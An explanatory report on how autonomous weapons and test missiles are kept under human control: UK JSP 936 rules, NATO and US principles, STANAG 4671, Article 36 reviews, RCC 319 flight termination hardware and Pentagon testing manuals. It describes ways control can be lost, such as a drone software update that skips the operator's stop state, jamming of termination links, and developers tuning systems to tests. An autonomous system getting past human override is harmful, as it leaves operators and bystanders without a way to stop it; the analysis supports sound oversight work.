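The JSP 936 policy requires "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement", but does not specifically require an off-switch. For each agreed use, a team must state where that involvement occurs and who is accountable. The involvement could take place during an attack, or it could consist of setting the weapon's limits before launch.

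The campaign group Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that the ministry's claims about AI weapons were "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The ministry has a reason to avoid a single rule, because the crew of a gun defending a ship has far less time to act than the operators of a munition that circles for half an hour. But the public text contains no test for what is "appropriate", so two officials could judge the same arrangement differently. Human involvement can also fail. Cole and Wilkinson cite an alleged case from the Iran war in which an algorithm reportedly used outdated data to identify a school as a target, and the people checking it missed the error.

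The clause closest to a shutdown rule requires the ministry to halt a system's development or deployment "in a safe manner" if the system causes severe harm or presents a catastrophic risk. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. A commander could comply by grounding every munition of a faulty type, even if one already in the air continued towards its target.

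Designers must also consider what happens when an enemy pushes a system outside its domain. The policy mentions two options, "fail safe" and "fail operational". If a supply robot fails safe by stopping whenever it loses its radio signal, anyone with a jammer can strand it. If it fails operational and keeps driving, the supplies may arrive, but its supervisor can no longer stop it.

### Who owns the risk

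Risk owners must judge whether the evidence for a system is adequate throughout its life. The level of approval depends on a rating that combines the likelihood and impact of ethical harm:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | Senior committees for the whole of defence |
| Moderate or minor | The ministry's main subdivisions, which may delegate the decision |

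Officials rate the "residual" risk, meaning the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. If designers list the off-switch as a safeguard, the rating may fall from major to moderate, and a less senior official may then approve the system. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that the switch works before accepting the lower rating.

Each main subdivision must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. All the major organisations had done so by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When a system moves from development into service, the officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept its risks. Boards must send the second permanent under secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that auditors can check.

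### A safety-case claim for a ground robot

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse any special dangers of AI and include them in the safety case for the whole system. Two defence standards, 00-056 for systems and 00-055 for software, contain the detailed requirements. Standard 00-056 defines "safe" as free from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", so the case does not have to show that harm is impossible. If the AI is too complex or unpredictable for teams to produce adequate evidence, the ministry must not adopt it.

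Suppose that a supply robot drives itself at up to 5 metres a second (18 kilometres an hour) while a supervisor watches. Its approved domain is grassland, wet or dry, with slopes of up to 5 degrees. One claim in its safety case, with invented figures, could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Once the supervisor presses "stop", the robot halts within 10 metres anywhere in its approved domain. |
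| Argument | A circuit separate from the driving software applies the brakes. The signal and brakes take 0.7 seconds to act, during which the robot travels 3.5 metres. Braking at 2 metres per second squared on flat, wet grass takes another 6.25 metres, for a total of 9.75. |
| Evidence | The robot stopped within 10 metres in all 60 tests on flat, wet grass, including some in which engineers made the driving software demand full speed. |
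| Gap | Nobody has tested the brakes on a slope. |

On a 5-degree downhill slope, gravity cancels over two-fifths of the braking and the robot needs about 14.5 metres to stop, so the claim is false for part of the domain. The team could restrict the robot to flat ground, fit better brakes or limit its speed to 4 metres a second, which brings the calculated distance to just under 10 metres. It would still need to test the solution.

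Even on flat ground, 60 successes do not rule out a failure rate of about one in twenty, at 95 per cent confidence. The claim also covers only what happens after the supervisor presses the button. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice a person in the way, the robot travels another 7.5 metres in that time. Jamming could block the signal, so the safety case needs a separate claim about what the robot does when it receives no signal. If the robot carried a gun, the safety case would also need a claim about the gun.

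### NATO's governability principle and the 2023 declaration

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. One of them, "governability", requires AI applications to allow for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems" when they show unintended behaviour. This is looser than the American "Governable" principle, which requires an ability to disengage or deactivate, because NATO lists those steps only as examples. An ally could therefore argue that switching a drone to manual control satisfies NATO's principle. Neither principle sets a time limit for intervening.

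NATO's reliability principle requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them throughout a system's life. JSP 936 is stricter because it also requires evidence of safe behaviour outside the intended conditions. However, the British text is weaker on deactivation, which none of its five ethical principles mentions, although the ministry describes the principles as closely aligned with NATO's. The closest is "responsibility", which requires clearly defined means of human control.

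The allies have begun to build ways to check compliance. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the revised strategy requires allied test facilities to be able to tell whether AI is safe and follows the principles. The 2021 strategy had said only that national test centres "could support" NATO's ambitions. A NATO board was also developing a certification standard for responsible AI when the UK issued JSP 936. Without such a standard, two centres could test the same drone and disagree about whether it was governable.

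The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. Its provision on deactivation closely resembles NATO's. States should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". States should also make sure that critical safety features have not deteriorated in AI that keeps learning or receiving updates. This would cover an off-switch that worked in the original software but failed after an update.

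The declaration is not legally binding. Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed it as of November 2023, and more have joined since.

### Emergency recovery for large drones

Engineers can test compliance much more directly under NATO's *STANAG 4671*, an airworthiness standard for military drones. It applies mainly to fixed-wing drones with take-off weights of 150 to 20,000 kilograms that regularly share airspace with other aircraft. Under the first edition's emergency recovery clause, USAR.U1412, designers can provide a flight termination system (which ends normal flight immediately), a recovery procedure that reduces the danger to people on the ground, or a combination of the two. Either the crew or the aircraft may start the recovery procedure.

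The procedure could send the drone to a site where a crash is unlikely to kill anyone, turn it towards home to regain its radio link, or make it circle a chosen point. The chosen procedure must work throughout the flight envelope, in the worst combination of environmental conditions. It needs protection against accidental activation and, if it uses electricity, a supply that switches automatically to a battery when the main generators fail. Designers cannot comply by blowing up the whole aircraft in flight, but the guidance allows explosives as part of a termination system, so a small charge could release a parachute, for example.

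The standard also sets numerical limits on failures. A catastrophic failure is one that could kill someone, such as an uncontrolled crash. If designers cannot meet the limits for each type of failure, they should still show that catastrophic failures of all types together will occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours. To show this through flight testing alone, at 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 300,000 hours without such a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight. The guidance therefore lets them combine the failure rates of individual parts in a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures can together cause a crash.

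These requirements protect people from the aircraft, not from its weapons. The first edition excludes the carriage and release of weapons, deliberate interference with the control link, and flight in which the crew cannot predict the drone's actions. It would largely not cover a munition that chose its own route and target. National authorities can still certify an armed drone if its weapon functions, when inactive, are sufficiently separate from the rest of the system. The current edition is NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019).

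### What an Article 36 reviewer asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, note that it has conducted legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974.

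A reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is indiscriminate by nature, and whether it would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. If the weapon selects its own targets, the reviewer must also consider whether soldiers using it as planned could distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take the precautions the law requires.

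One of those precautions, in Article 57 of the protocol, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This could support requiring an abort link on every weapon, although it can be argued that nothing becomes "apparent" to a crew that has no contact with its munition, just as artillery crews cannot recall a shell. But a shell lands within a minute or two at a place its crew has chosen, whereas an autonomous munition may search for half an hour while civilians move into the area. A reviewer who accepts a munition without an abort link therefore needs stronger evidence that the area will remain free of civilians.

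The result of a legal review depends heavily on the operating envelope the reviewer assumes. Suppose a munition's software correctly identifies 98 per cent of tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank. In a stretch of desert with 10 tanks and 5 civilian vehicles, only about one in 2,000 of the vehicles it labels as tanks will be civilian. In a town with 2 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, about half will be. With the same software accuracy, the munition could be lawful in the desert and indiscriminate in the town.

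Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, so they could approve this munition for open desert only. That condition is useful only if the people who plan attacks know about it. The area limits that JSP 936 requires could enforce it in the weapon. The policy requires legal advice at the start of an AI project and at later stages where relevant, but it mentions legal reviews only in passing and does not explain how to turn a reviewer's conditions into software limits.

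### When software changes after approval

A software update can invalidate the figures a legal reviewer relied on. If an update helped the munition find camouflaged tanks but raised its error rate for civilian vehicles from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, a reviewer would need to reconsider the approval, even though the weapon's airframe, warhead and name had not changed.

JSP 936 requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update. One danger is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an earlier skill as it learns a new one. Wood and Hamilton add that small changes to the data or training process can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. They also note that testing can take longer than a supplier needs to produce the next version. If a supplier retrained a model every week and the review took 12 weeks, the approved version would be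 about 12 versions behind the latest one by the time soldiers received it.

Wood and Hamilton propose that NATO militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development instead of starting at the end. The advisers would give their views when a company wanted them and would not add another layer of oversight. Wood and Hamilton prefer this to simply cutting rules, many of which exist because of past accidents, some of them fatal. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, also favour oversight throughout a system's life, combined with constraints on its design.

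Early advice could prevent expensive mistakes. A lawyer who learned in the first month that a munition could not distinguish tanks from tractors might persuade its designers to add a sensor, whereas a reviewer who found out three years later could only reject the weapon or restrict its use. But because the advice is voluntary, a company with something to hide can avoid asking. Advisers who have worked with a design team for years may also find it hard to judge the result impartially. Separate officials could make the final decision, but they would need time to examine the evidence, which would bring back some of the delay.

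Continuous review also does not remove the need for testing. If each weekly version requires new field trials, the trials cause more delay than the lawyers do. One solution would be to approve a range of changes in advance. An update could enter service without a full review if, for example, it still mistook no more than one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank in a standard test. A different type of target or a new environment would require a new review. But developers may tune their software to the standard test, and the test goes out of date as the enemy adapts.

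### Which texts bind and which can be tested

| Text | Force | What an inspector could test |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Compulsory for ministry staff where it uses "must", but teams can adapt requirements | Behaviour inside and outside the approved domain, against targets the team has set |
| NATO's AI principles | A political commitment by the allies | Whether someone can deactivate a system, but not whether they can do it fast enough |
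| STANAG 4671 | Participating nations agree to put it into their certification rules, with any reservations they record | Emergency recovery, backup power and failure rates |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Not legally binding | Very little without more detailed national rules |
| Article 36 | Binding treaty law for parties to the protocol | Whether a review took place, if the state discloses it |

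Article 36 has the greatest legal force of these texts, but it does not prescribe a review method or require states to publish their reviews. STANAG 4671 has the clearest tests, though its first edition does not cover weapon release. JSP 936 could cover much of what the other two omit, since a ministry can order tests that a treaty would not describe.

Cole and Wilkinson want the British government to make testing mandatory and be more open about how it implements military AI. They note that the government's new investment plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. JSP 936 already requires several kinds of test, at least on paper, so greater openness would probably change more than a testing mandate would. If the ministry published which requirements teams adapt and how often, Parliament could see whether tests of behaviour outside the approved domain were routine or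 rare.

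## Flight termination systems on missile and drone test ranges

NATO's STANAG 4671 allows drone designers to fit a flight termination system but leaves much of the engineering to them. Test ranges specify these systems in far more detail because an experimental missile may veer towards bystanders. American ranges use the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, which covers everything from circuit design to the last radio check before launch. Sweden's Esrange Space Center follows the same standard with minor changes, according to its *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

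A range's safety office decides whether a test needs a flight termination system. If it does, range safety staff control the system, and the missile's developer may not activate any part of it without their approval. This keeps the decision to end a flight away from people who may want to save an expensive prototype.

### From tracking to the explosive charge

Range staff track the missile's position and speed using radar, a radio beacon or navigation equipment on the missile. Before launch, safety staff draw a destruct line on the map, some distance short of the places they must protect. If the missile is about to cross the line, the range safety officer orders the flight terminated.

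The line has to allow for delays and falling debris. Suppose a missile is flying level at 300 metres a second, 5 kilometres above the sea, towards a fishing harbour. If the displays and the officer together take 3 seconds to respond and the equipment on board takes another quarter of a second, the missile covers 975 metres before its flight ends. Without air resistance or wind, the wreckage would then fall for 32 seconds and travel another 9.6 kilometres, so the line must be at least 10.6 kilometres from the harbour. Another 20 seconds of hesitation by the officer would add 6 kilometres to that distance.

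The officer's order goes out as a coded radio signal, commonly at 421, 425 or 428 megahertz. In one version, the receiver responds to combinations of four tones. Tones A and C together mean "arm", and tones A and B mean "terminate", but the receiver ignores "terminate" unless "arm" came first. This makes a stray signal less likely to destroy a healthy missile. Over 95 per cent of the directions around the vehicle, the signal must also have about 16 times the minimum power for reliable operation.

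The receiver's output then triggers a device that ends the flight. Operators cannot switch off a burning solid-fuel motor, so an explosive charge splits its casing, which releases the pressure and stops the thrust. On the Space Shuttle's boosters, the charges cut the casing along 70 per cent of its length, according to *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*, a NASA engineering guide. For a liquid-fuel engine, the system can close the fuel valves or rupture the tanks. For a drone, it may be better to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft falls out of controlled flight and cannot glide.

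Whatever the method, termination must be irrevocable and must not detonate the propellant. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the action.

Some systems also fire automatically if the receiver loses the range's continuous radio tone for longer than a preset time. This fail-safe prevents a missile from flying on after the officer can no longer stop it, but it also means that interference can destroy a working missile. To reduce that risk, designers can connect two receivers so that neither acts on a lost signal unless the other has lost it too.

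### Moving the decision on board

A radio command from the ground usually needs a clear line of sight to the missile. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) puts the radio horizon at typically 40 to 60 kilometres, much less than the range of many new weapons.

Relays can extend the link, but each kind has drawbacks. A signal sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit takes at least 240 milliseconds to go up and down, which would use nearly all of the usual 250-millisecond allowance. Satellites in lower orbits have shorter delays, but ranges have yet to settle how to certify them for this purpose. Relay aircraft need crews, fuel and a place in the schedule. Ground stations are vulnerable to bad weather and to animals that dig and chew near the radars.

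An autonomous flight termination system uses software on the vehicle, instead of the officer, to decide whether to end the flight. Before launch, safety staff load a file of boundaries and other rules. In flight, the system calculates the vehicle's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, checks it against the rules, and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks one. Unlike the monitors on some AI-flown aircraft, it does not try to steer the vehicle back within its limits.

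NASA first flew test hardware for autonomous flight termination in April 2006, on a sounding rocket at White Sands in New Mexico. Agte and colleagues report that autonomous termination is now standard on space launches by NASA and the US Space Force, but that the other armed services have not adopted it. Its main advantages are that it works beyond the horizon, needs less equipment on the ground and allows more frequent launches.

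The article, by two Navy specialists and an academic, argues for wider adoption but gives no general figure for the savings, which depend on the mission. Its case is strongest for long-range weapons, because the horizon limits a ground transmitter's reach however much the range spends. The benefit is less obvious for a short-range missile flown over a test range that already has radars and transmitters.

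Automating flight termination replaces work on the ground during the flight with preparation beforehand. The software can apply only the rules in its file, so it cannot react to an unforeseen situation as a safety officer can. The Range Commanders Council therefore wants two organisations to validate the file independently. Testers must feed the system simulated flights and show that it fires when a vehicle breaks a rule and at no other time. The system also needs at least two independent sources of tracking data, with no gap longer than three seconds. Even then, it may replace the radio command only if the range specifically approves it for that mission and vehicle.

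### What RCC 319 requires of the hardware

A flight termination system must keep working when the rest of the missile fails, so RCC 319 requires it to operate independently of every other system on the vehicle, with its own main power source. It may share a component with the missile only if the safety office approves and there is proof that sharing will not reduce reliability.

No single failure may disable a flight termination system. Designers normally meet this rule with two "strings", each a separate path from a receiver to a firing device with its own battery, cables and connectors. They should mount the strings as far apart as possible, ideally on opposite sides of the vehicle, and point matching components in different directions so that one jolt does not affect both in the same way. They do not have to duplicate antennas and other passive parts. With special approval, they may use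 a single explosive charge if a separate device at each end can set it off.

Drones with an autopilot can meet the rule more cheaply by combining one dedicated termination string with a termination command sent over the ordinary control link. The dedicated string must have priority, and no fault in the control link may disable it.

The tests start long before the missile reaches the range and continue until the final hour.

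| Stage | Examples of tests |
|---|---|
| Qualifying a design | Sample electronic units go through at least 24 temperature cycles, typically from −34°C to 71°C |
| Accepting each electronic unit | 10 "burn-in" cycles to expose early faults, then 8 more, typically from −24°C to 61°C |
| Within 180 days of flight | Bench tests of receivers and other electronics |
| Within 10 days | Checks on several types of explosive initiator |
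| Within 3 days | A test of the whole chain on flight batteries, with simulators in place of the initiators |
| Within 1 hour | A test of the radio link from the range's transmitter, with the firing devices safe |

After each flight, engineers review the flight termination system's data, even if nobody needed to use the system. Any failure or anomaly automatically revokes approval for later flights until the safety office accepts an explanation and a remedy.

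Ranges can adapt the requirements to each vehicle and grant waivers even when non-compliance significantly increases the risk. A reviewer who is told that a missile "met RCC 319" should therefore ask to see the adapted requirements and any waivers.

### The reliability goal and the zero-failure rule

RCC 319 sets a reliability goal of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence, which means there should be strong evidence that the system would fail no more than once in a thousand uses. A short calculation gives the number of tests needed to show this directly.

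Suppose that a system has a true reliability of R. The chance that it works in n independent trials in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or R<sup>n</sup>. Testers who see n successes and no failures can claim a reliability of at least R, with confidence C, if a system with reliability R or worse would have had only a small chance of producing that result:

R<sup>n</sup> ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because R is less than 1, ln(R) is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

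n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Testers need 2,995 trials without a failure to demonstrate the RCC 319 goal of 0.999 reliability at 95% confidence. This is ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or 2,994.2, rounded up. One failure would raise the total to about 4,740. A programme that flew 20 missiles a year and deliberately destroyed each one would need almost 150 years to complete 2,995 trials.

Testing components separately on the ground is cheaper but still takes a large number of trials. If a string had ten components and failed if any one of them failed, each would need a reliability of about 0.9999. Showing that by testing alone would take about 30,000 successful trials of each component.

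Designers rely mainly on analysis to show that a system meets the 0.999 reliability goal. The Range Commanders Council calls this figure a "statistically predicted reliability". Engineers calculate it from the expected failure rates of individual parts, using a military handbook dated 1991, and assume that the system must work for at least one and a half times the length of the planned flight. The standard treats the requirement as met if the system follows the design rules and passes the component tests and pre-flight checks.

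These tests are still useful because heating a receiver above the temperatures expected in flight can expose a weak joint, and testing the whole chain can reveal a wrongly connected cable. But they can't measure a failure rate of one in a thousand. A calculation based on worn or defective parts will also leave out mistakes that nobody thought of, which the standard partly addresses by requiring a separate analysis of software, procedural and human errors.

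Guidance in the Federal Register (2025) distinguishes "highly reliable" flight safety systems from "reduced reliability" ones, which US civil regulations also allow for some launches.

### What a second string adds

Redundancy can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose each string fails 3 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both strings fail together in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of uses, so the pair has a reliability of 0.9991. By the zero-failure rule, testers need only 99 successful trials to show that a string is at least 97 per cent reliable. If the other string has the same design, those 99 trials also support the 0.9991 figure for the pair, which would take about 3,000 trials to show by testing the pair directly.

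A second string reduces failures this much only if the two strings fail independently. Both may contain batteries from the same bad batch or software with the same error, or a fire may reach both. Suppose a tenth of each string's failures have a cause that also disables the other. Shared causes then disable both strings in 0.003 of uses. Each string fails for its own reasons in another 0.027, and both do so by coincidence in about 0.0007. The pair therefore fails in about 0.0037 of uses, about four times as often as an independent pair.

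| Arrangement | Chance of failure | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One string | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Two independent strings | 0.03<sup>2</sup> = 0.0009 | 0.9991 |
| Two strings, a tenth of failures shared | 0.003 + 0.027<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.0037 | 0.996 |
| Three strings, a tenth of failures shared by all | 0.003 + 0.027<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0030 | 0.997 |

A third string hardly helps, because it does not remove the shared cause. Two such strings can reach a combined reliability of 0.999 only if no more than about one in 280 of each string's failures is shared. Testing 99 strings one at a time would not show whether the pair meets that limit. Showing this would take thousands of trials of the complete pair, or a convincing argument that designers had found and removed the common causes.

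This is why the rules require separate batteries, cables and mountings. In practice, designers could duplicate only some parts on the Shuttle boosters. *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* lists two antennas, two receivers and two detonators on each booster, but only one distributor box and one safe-and-arm device, which keeps the explosives safe until needed. A single box can contain two separate circuits, but a blow that crushes the box may destroy both.

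The two strings on a missile also depend on the same order from the ground. If the officer does not give it, neither will act, however well the engineers have separated them.

### A termination that worked and a warning that came late

On 1 November 2023, the US Space Force terminated the flight of an unarmed Minuteman III intercontinental missile over the Pacific after something went wrong during a test launch from California. *Minuteman III Test Provides Vital Data Before Termination*, a notice from Space Launch Delta 30, the unit that runs the range, reports that the flight was terminated safely and that a group would investigate the cause.

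The case shows that the chain can work on a large missile in a real emergency, but it is very weak statistical evidence. By the zero-failure rule, one success in one trial supports a reliability of only 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence. Evidence for a reliability of 0.999 has to come from the design analysis and ground tests.

A drone accident off Point Mugu, California, on 16 November 2013 shows what can go wrong before anyone gives a termination order. The Navy was flying a BQM-74 target drone towards the cruiser USS *Chancellorsville* so the crew could practise tracking it. NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* reports that the controllers ordered the drone to turn away, but it flew on and hit the ship. The impact made a hole about a metre wide and started a fire that gave two sailors minor burns. Repairs took about six months and cost about $30 million.

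The drone struck the Chancellorsville at 13:14:00, and the test conductor called "Rogue Drone" 17 seconds later, according to Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a blog post that quotes the Navy's investigation. The drone could fly at up to 515 knots (265 metres a second). At that speed, a warning 17 seconds before impact would have come when the drone was 4.5 kilometres away.

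Several things delayed the response. Radar displays in earlier exercises had continued to show drones approaching the ship after they had turned away, so a track heading for the ship did not look unusual. The control team knew its equipment had malfunctioned several times that day, but did not tell the ship. The ship's weapons system recommended firing at the drone, but the crew did not act on it. In his report, Admiral Harry Harris, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, blamed "false confidence in the system" for the delay in recognising the problem and responding.

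Neither account mentions a separate termination system on the drone or an attempt to use one, so the accident is not evidence that hardware built to RCC 319 failed. The ordinary control link failed first, and the people who could still have stopped the drone recognised the danger too late. The 0.999 reliability goal applies only to the termination system, so it does not cover a person's delay in deciding to use it.

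An automatic fail-safe might have helped if the drone had lost its control signal completely, but might not have if the drone was still receiving a signal and failing to carry out the order. The Range Commanders Council also warns designers that a fault could prevent the equipment from detecting that it has lost a valid control link.

### Why fielded weapons usually go without it

The termination system is usually test equipment, not part of the weapon that troops receive. The HARM, an American missile that attacks enemy radars, entered full production in 1983 and went out of production in the early 2000s. Agte and colleagues report that a team still builds new telemetry and termination modules for it to support test events. The Navy also uses a module of this type in a supersonic target made from HARM parts, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative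 combat aircraft*.

Several practical reasons probably explain the removal. A missile has little space or weight to spare, and test versions often carry the module where the warhead would go. A ground transmitter can't reach a missile beyond the horizon. A receiver that accepts a destruct command gives the enemy something to attack, and if the missile is designed to destroy itself when it loses the signal, the enemy could destroy it by jamming, without knowing the code. Troops also can't clear people from under a missile's route as a range can, so breaking the missile up in flight may not be safe.

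The checks would also be difficult to reproduce in combat. Range staff test the whole chain within three days of a flight and the radio link within an hour of it, but a combat missile may spend years in storage before a crew fires it at a few minutes' notice.

Removing the termination system limits what range results can show about combat. Suppose that a new munition makes 40 test flights, and the safety officer terminates two of them because the munition is heading out of the cleared area. Nothing crosses the boundary, so the range keeps a perfect safety record. But without the termination system, the munition would have left the area in 5 per cent of its flights. Those two flights count against the munition under the US directive's rule on keeping attacks within the intended area, even though the range's equipment worked.

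Replacing the module with a live warhead may also change the vehicle's weight, balance and wiring, so testers need evidence that the combat version flies like the one they tested. Similarly, under RCC 319, ranges that have accepted a termination component in one vehicle do not automatically accept it in another, or even in a different part of the same vehicle.

An armed force could instead leave an autonomous termination system in the weapon. The system would need no radio link to an officer and could enforce a boundary far beyond the horizon. But it would need to determine its position, and an enemy may jam satellite navigation for much longer than the three seconds that RCC 319 allows for gaps in tracking. If the system ended the flight after three seconds of jamming, the enemy could use a jammer to destroy the weapon. If it relied on motion sensors instead, its position error would grow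 until the boundary it enforced no longer matched the one the commander had set.

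## How the Pentagon tests autonomous systems

A range safety officer can destroy a missile that strays during a test, but the version that troops receive usually has to stay within its limits without that help. The Pentagon relies on testing to show that it will. Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 sets the basic testing requirements for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme takes and whether or not the Pentagon's central test offices oversee it.

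Besides running the usual developmental and operational tests, testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody programmed and that arises from the way parts interact. The Department of Defense requires programmes to test changes made after the first operational tests to check that they have not degraded critical safety features, which software engineers call regression testing. The armed service or agency that owns the weapon must also arrange monitoring to detect when its design or surroundings have changed enough to need new tests.

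### Operating states and the transition matrix

The directive organises retesting around a weapon's "operating states". A state is a variable, or list of variables, that reflects the system's current status. A state transition matrix is a table of the moves the system can make between states. If an update adds or revises a state, testers examine how the weapon behaves in it. If an update changes the matrix, the whole system "may require" another operational test. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides whether it does. Congress created the director's office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work.

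A hypothetical drone carries four missiles and has five states. When idle, it circles with its weapons locked and waits for a task. It can then search for a target, track it, and engage it by firing one missile. When stopped, it also circles with its weapons locked, but it cannot accept a task until an operator resets it.

| From | To idle | To search | To track | To engage | To stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
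| Idle | – | Yes, if an operator assigns a task | No | No | Yes |
| Search | No | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | No | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Engage | No | No | No | – | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes, if an operator resets it | No | No | No | – |

An operator can stop the drone from any other state in one step. The drone also stops automatically after each shot, because "stopped" is the only state it can enter from "engage". It cannot fire a second missile until an operator has reset it and assigned another task.

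Suppose that crews complain about lorries escaping while the drone waits for a reset after a miss. Engineers write an update that lets it resume searching as soon as it has fired. The update changes only one cell of the matrix, the one for moving from "engage" to "search", but the drone can now search, track, engage and search again until it has fired all four missiles. It skips "stopped" after each shot, so the operator no longer decides whether it fires again.

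Repeating the old tests might not reveal the new route. The updated drone obeys every order to stop, whether it is idle, searching, tracking or engaging. To find the route, testers have to check both that the nine permitted moves in the original table still work and that the eleven forbidden ones are still impossible.

They can also check the matrix on paper by crossing out the "stopped" row and column and looking for a route from "engage" back to "engage". Before the update, no such route exists, because the "engage" row has no "yes" left. After the update, there is a route of three steps. This check takes a minute with five states, but a drone described by ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 states and more than a million possible moves between them, so engineers would need software to search them.

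A matrix also leaves out timing. The cell from "engage" to "stopped" contains a "yes" whether the move takes a tenth of a second or ten seconds. And the matrix includes only the moves the designers know about, so testers still have to try to provoke others on the real machine.

### What the test manuals ask for

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, took effect on 9 December 2024 and contains more detailed instructions for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must define the system's "operational space", then collect evidence and develop a rationale for its performance throughout that space. Their plans must account for surroundings that could push the system outside its expected limits. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, similarly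 calls for tests that stress a system to at least the limits of its expected missions, and sometimes beyond.

Manual 5000.101 treats human override as depending partly on what operators understand. Testers must assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also measure how quickly the system responds to users, and support safeguards for fielded systems, such as automatic disengagement or a return to an earlier version of the software. The manual does not set a pass mark for any of this. If a drone took ten seconds to stop after being told to, testers would have to record the delay, but someone else would have to decide whether it was too long.

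Testers must combine live equipment with simulated surroundings to explore failures that would be dangerous to stage for real. They must also check how accurately the simulation represents the system and its environment.

The strictest instructions require testers to keep an independent set of test data that shares no items with the training data and that developers never see. It should include unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs. These rules make it harder for developers to tune a system to its test, as long as testers replace data that has leaked or gone out of date.

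The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn rewards, or generative AI. The department intends to add them when test procedures mature. A weapon that uses these methods must still meet the directive's testing requirements, but its testers have less detailed instructions.

Two guidebooks from 2025 cover the earlier, developmental stage. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025) recommends testing emergent behaviour and cooperation between people and machines early enough to avoid costly redesign. It also recommends testing "calibrated trust", meaning that operators trust a system about as much as its performance justifies.

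The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* followed in September 2025. It warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often inconsistent, poorly defined or impossible to test, and that the performance of opaque software is unknown in untested scenarios. Removing the operator also moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designers, developers and testers. The guidebook recommends methods including boundary testing, failure-path testing and run-time assurance, but describes itself as "not a directive".

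A poorly chosen measure can also mislead. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators, because technical scores may not correspond directly to how well a system performs in operations. For example, a drone might identify 98 per cent of the tanks in a set of photographs, but too slowly to be useful against moving tanks.

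The department has since issued Manual 5000.103, which covers developmental testing against cyberattack (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). The new manual complements Manual 5000.101.

### Too many combinations to test

Suppose that eight conditions affect the invented drone: light, weather, terrain, type of target, camouflage, civilian traffic, jamming and the quality of its radio link. If each has four levels, there are 4<sup>8</sup>, or 65,536, combinations. At ten flights a day, trying each combination once would take 18 years. But under the zero-failure rule that missile ranges use, testers need about 300 successes, with no failures, to show that a failure rate is below 1 per cent. Testing every combination to that standard would take almost 20 million flights.

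Manual 5000.101 lists combinatorial testing among its methods. The simplest version is a pairwise design, which covers every combination of levels for every pair of conditions. The eight conditions form 28 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, which makes 448 combinations in total. A single flight covers 28 of them, and a standard statistical design covers each of the 448 twice in 32 flights. If the drone always loses its target in fog over water, two of those flights will reveal the fault.

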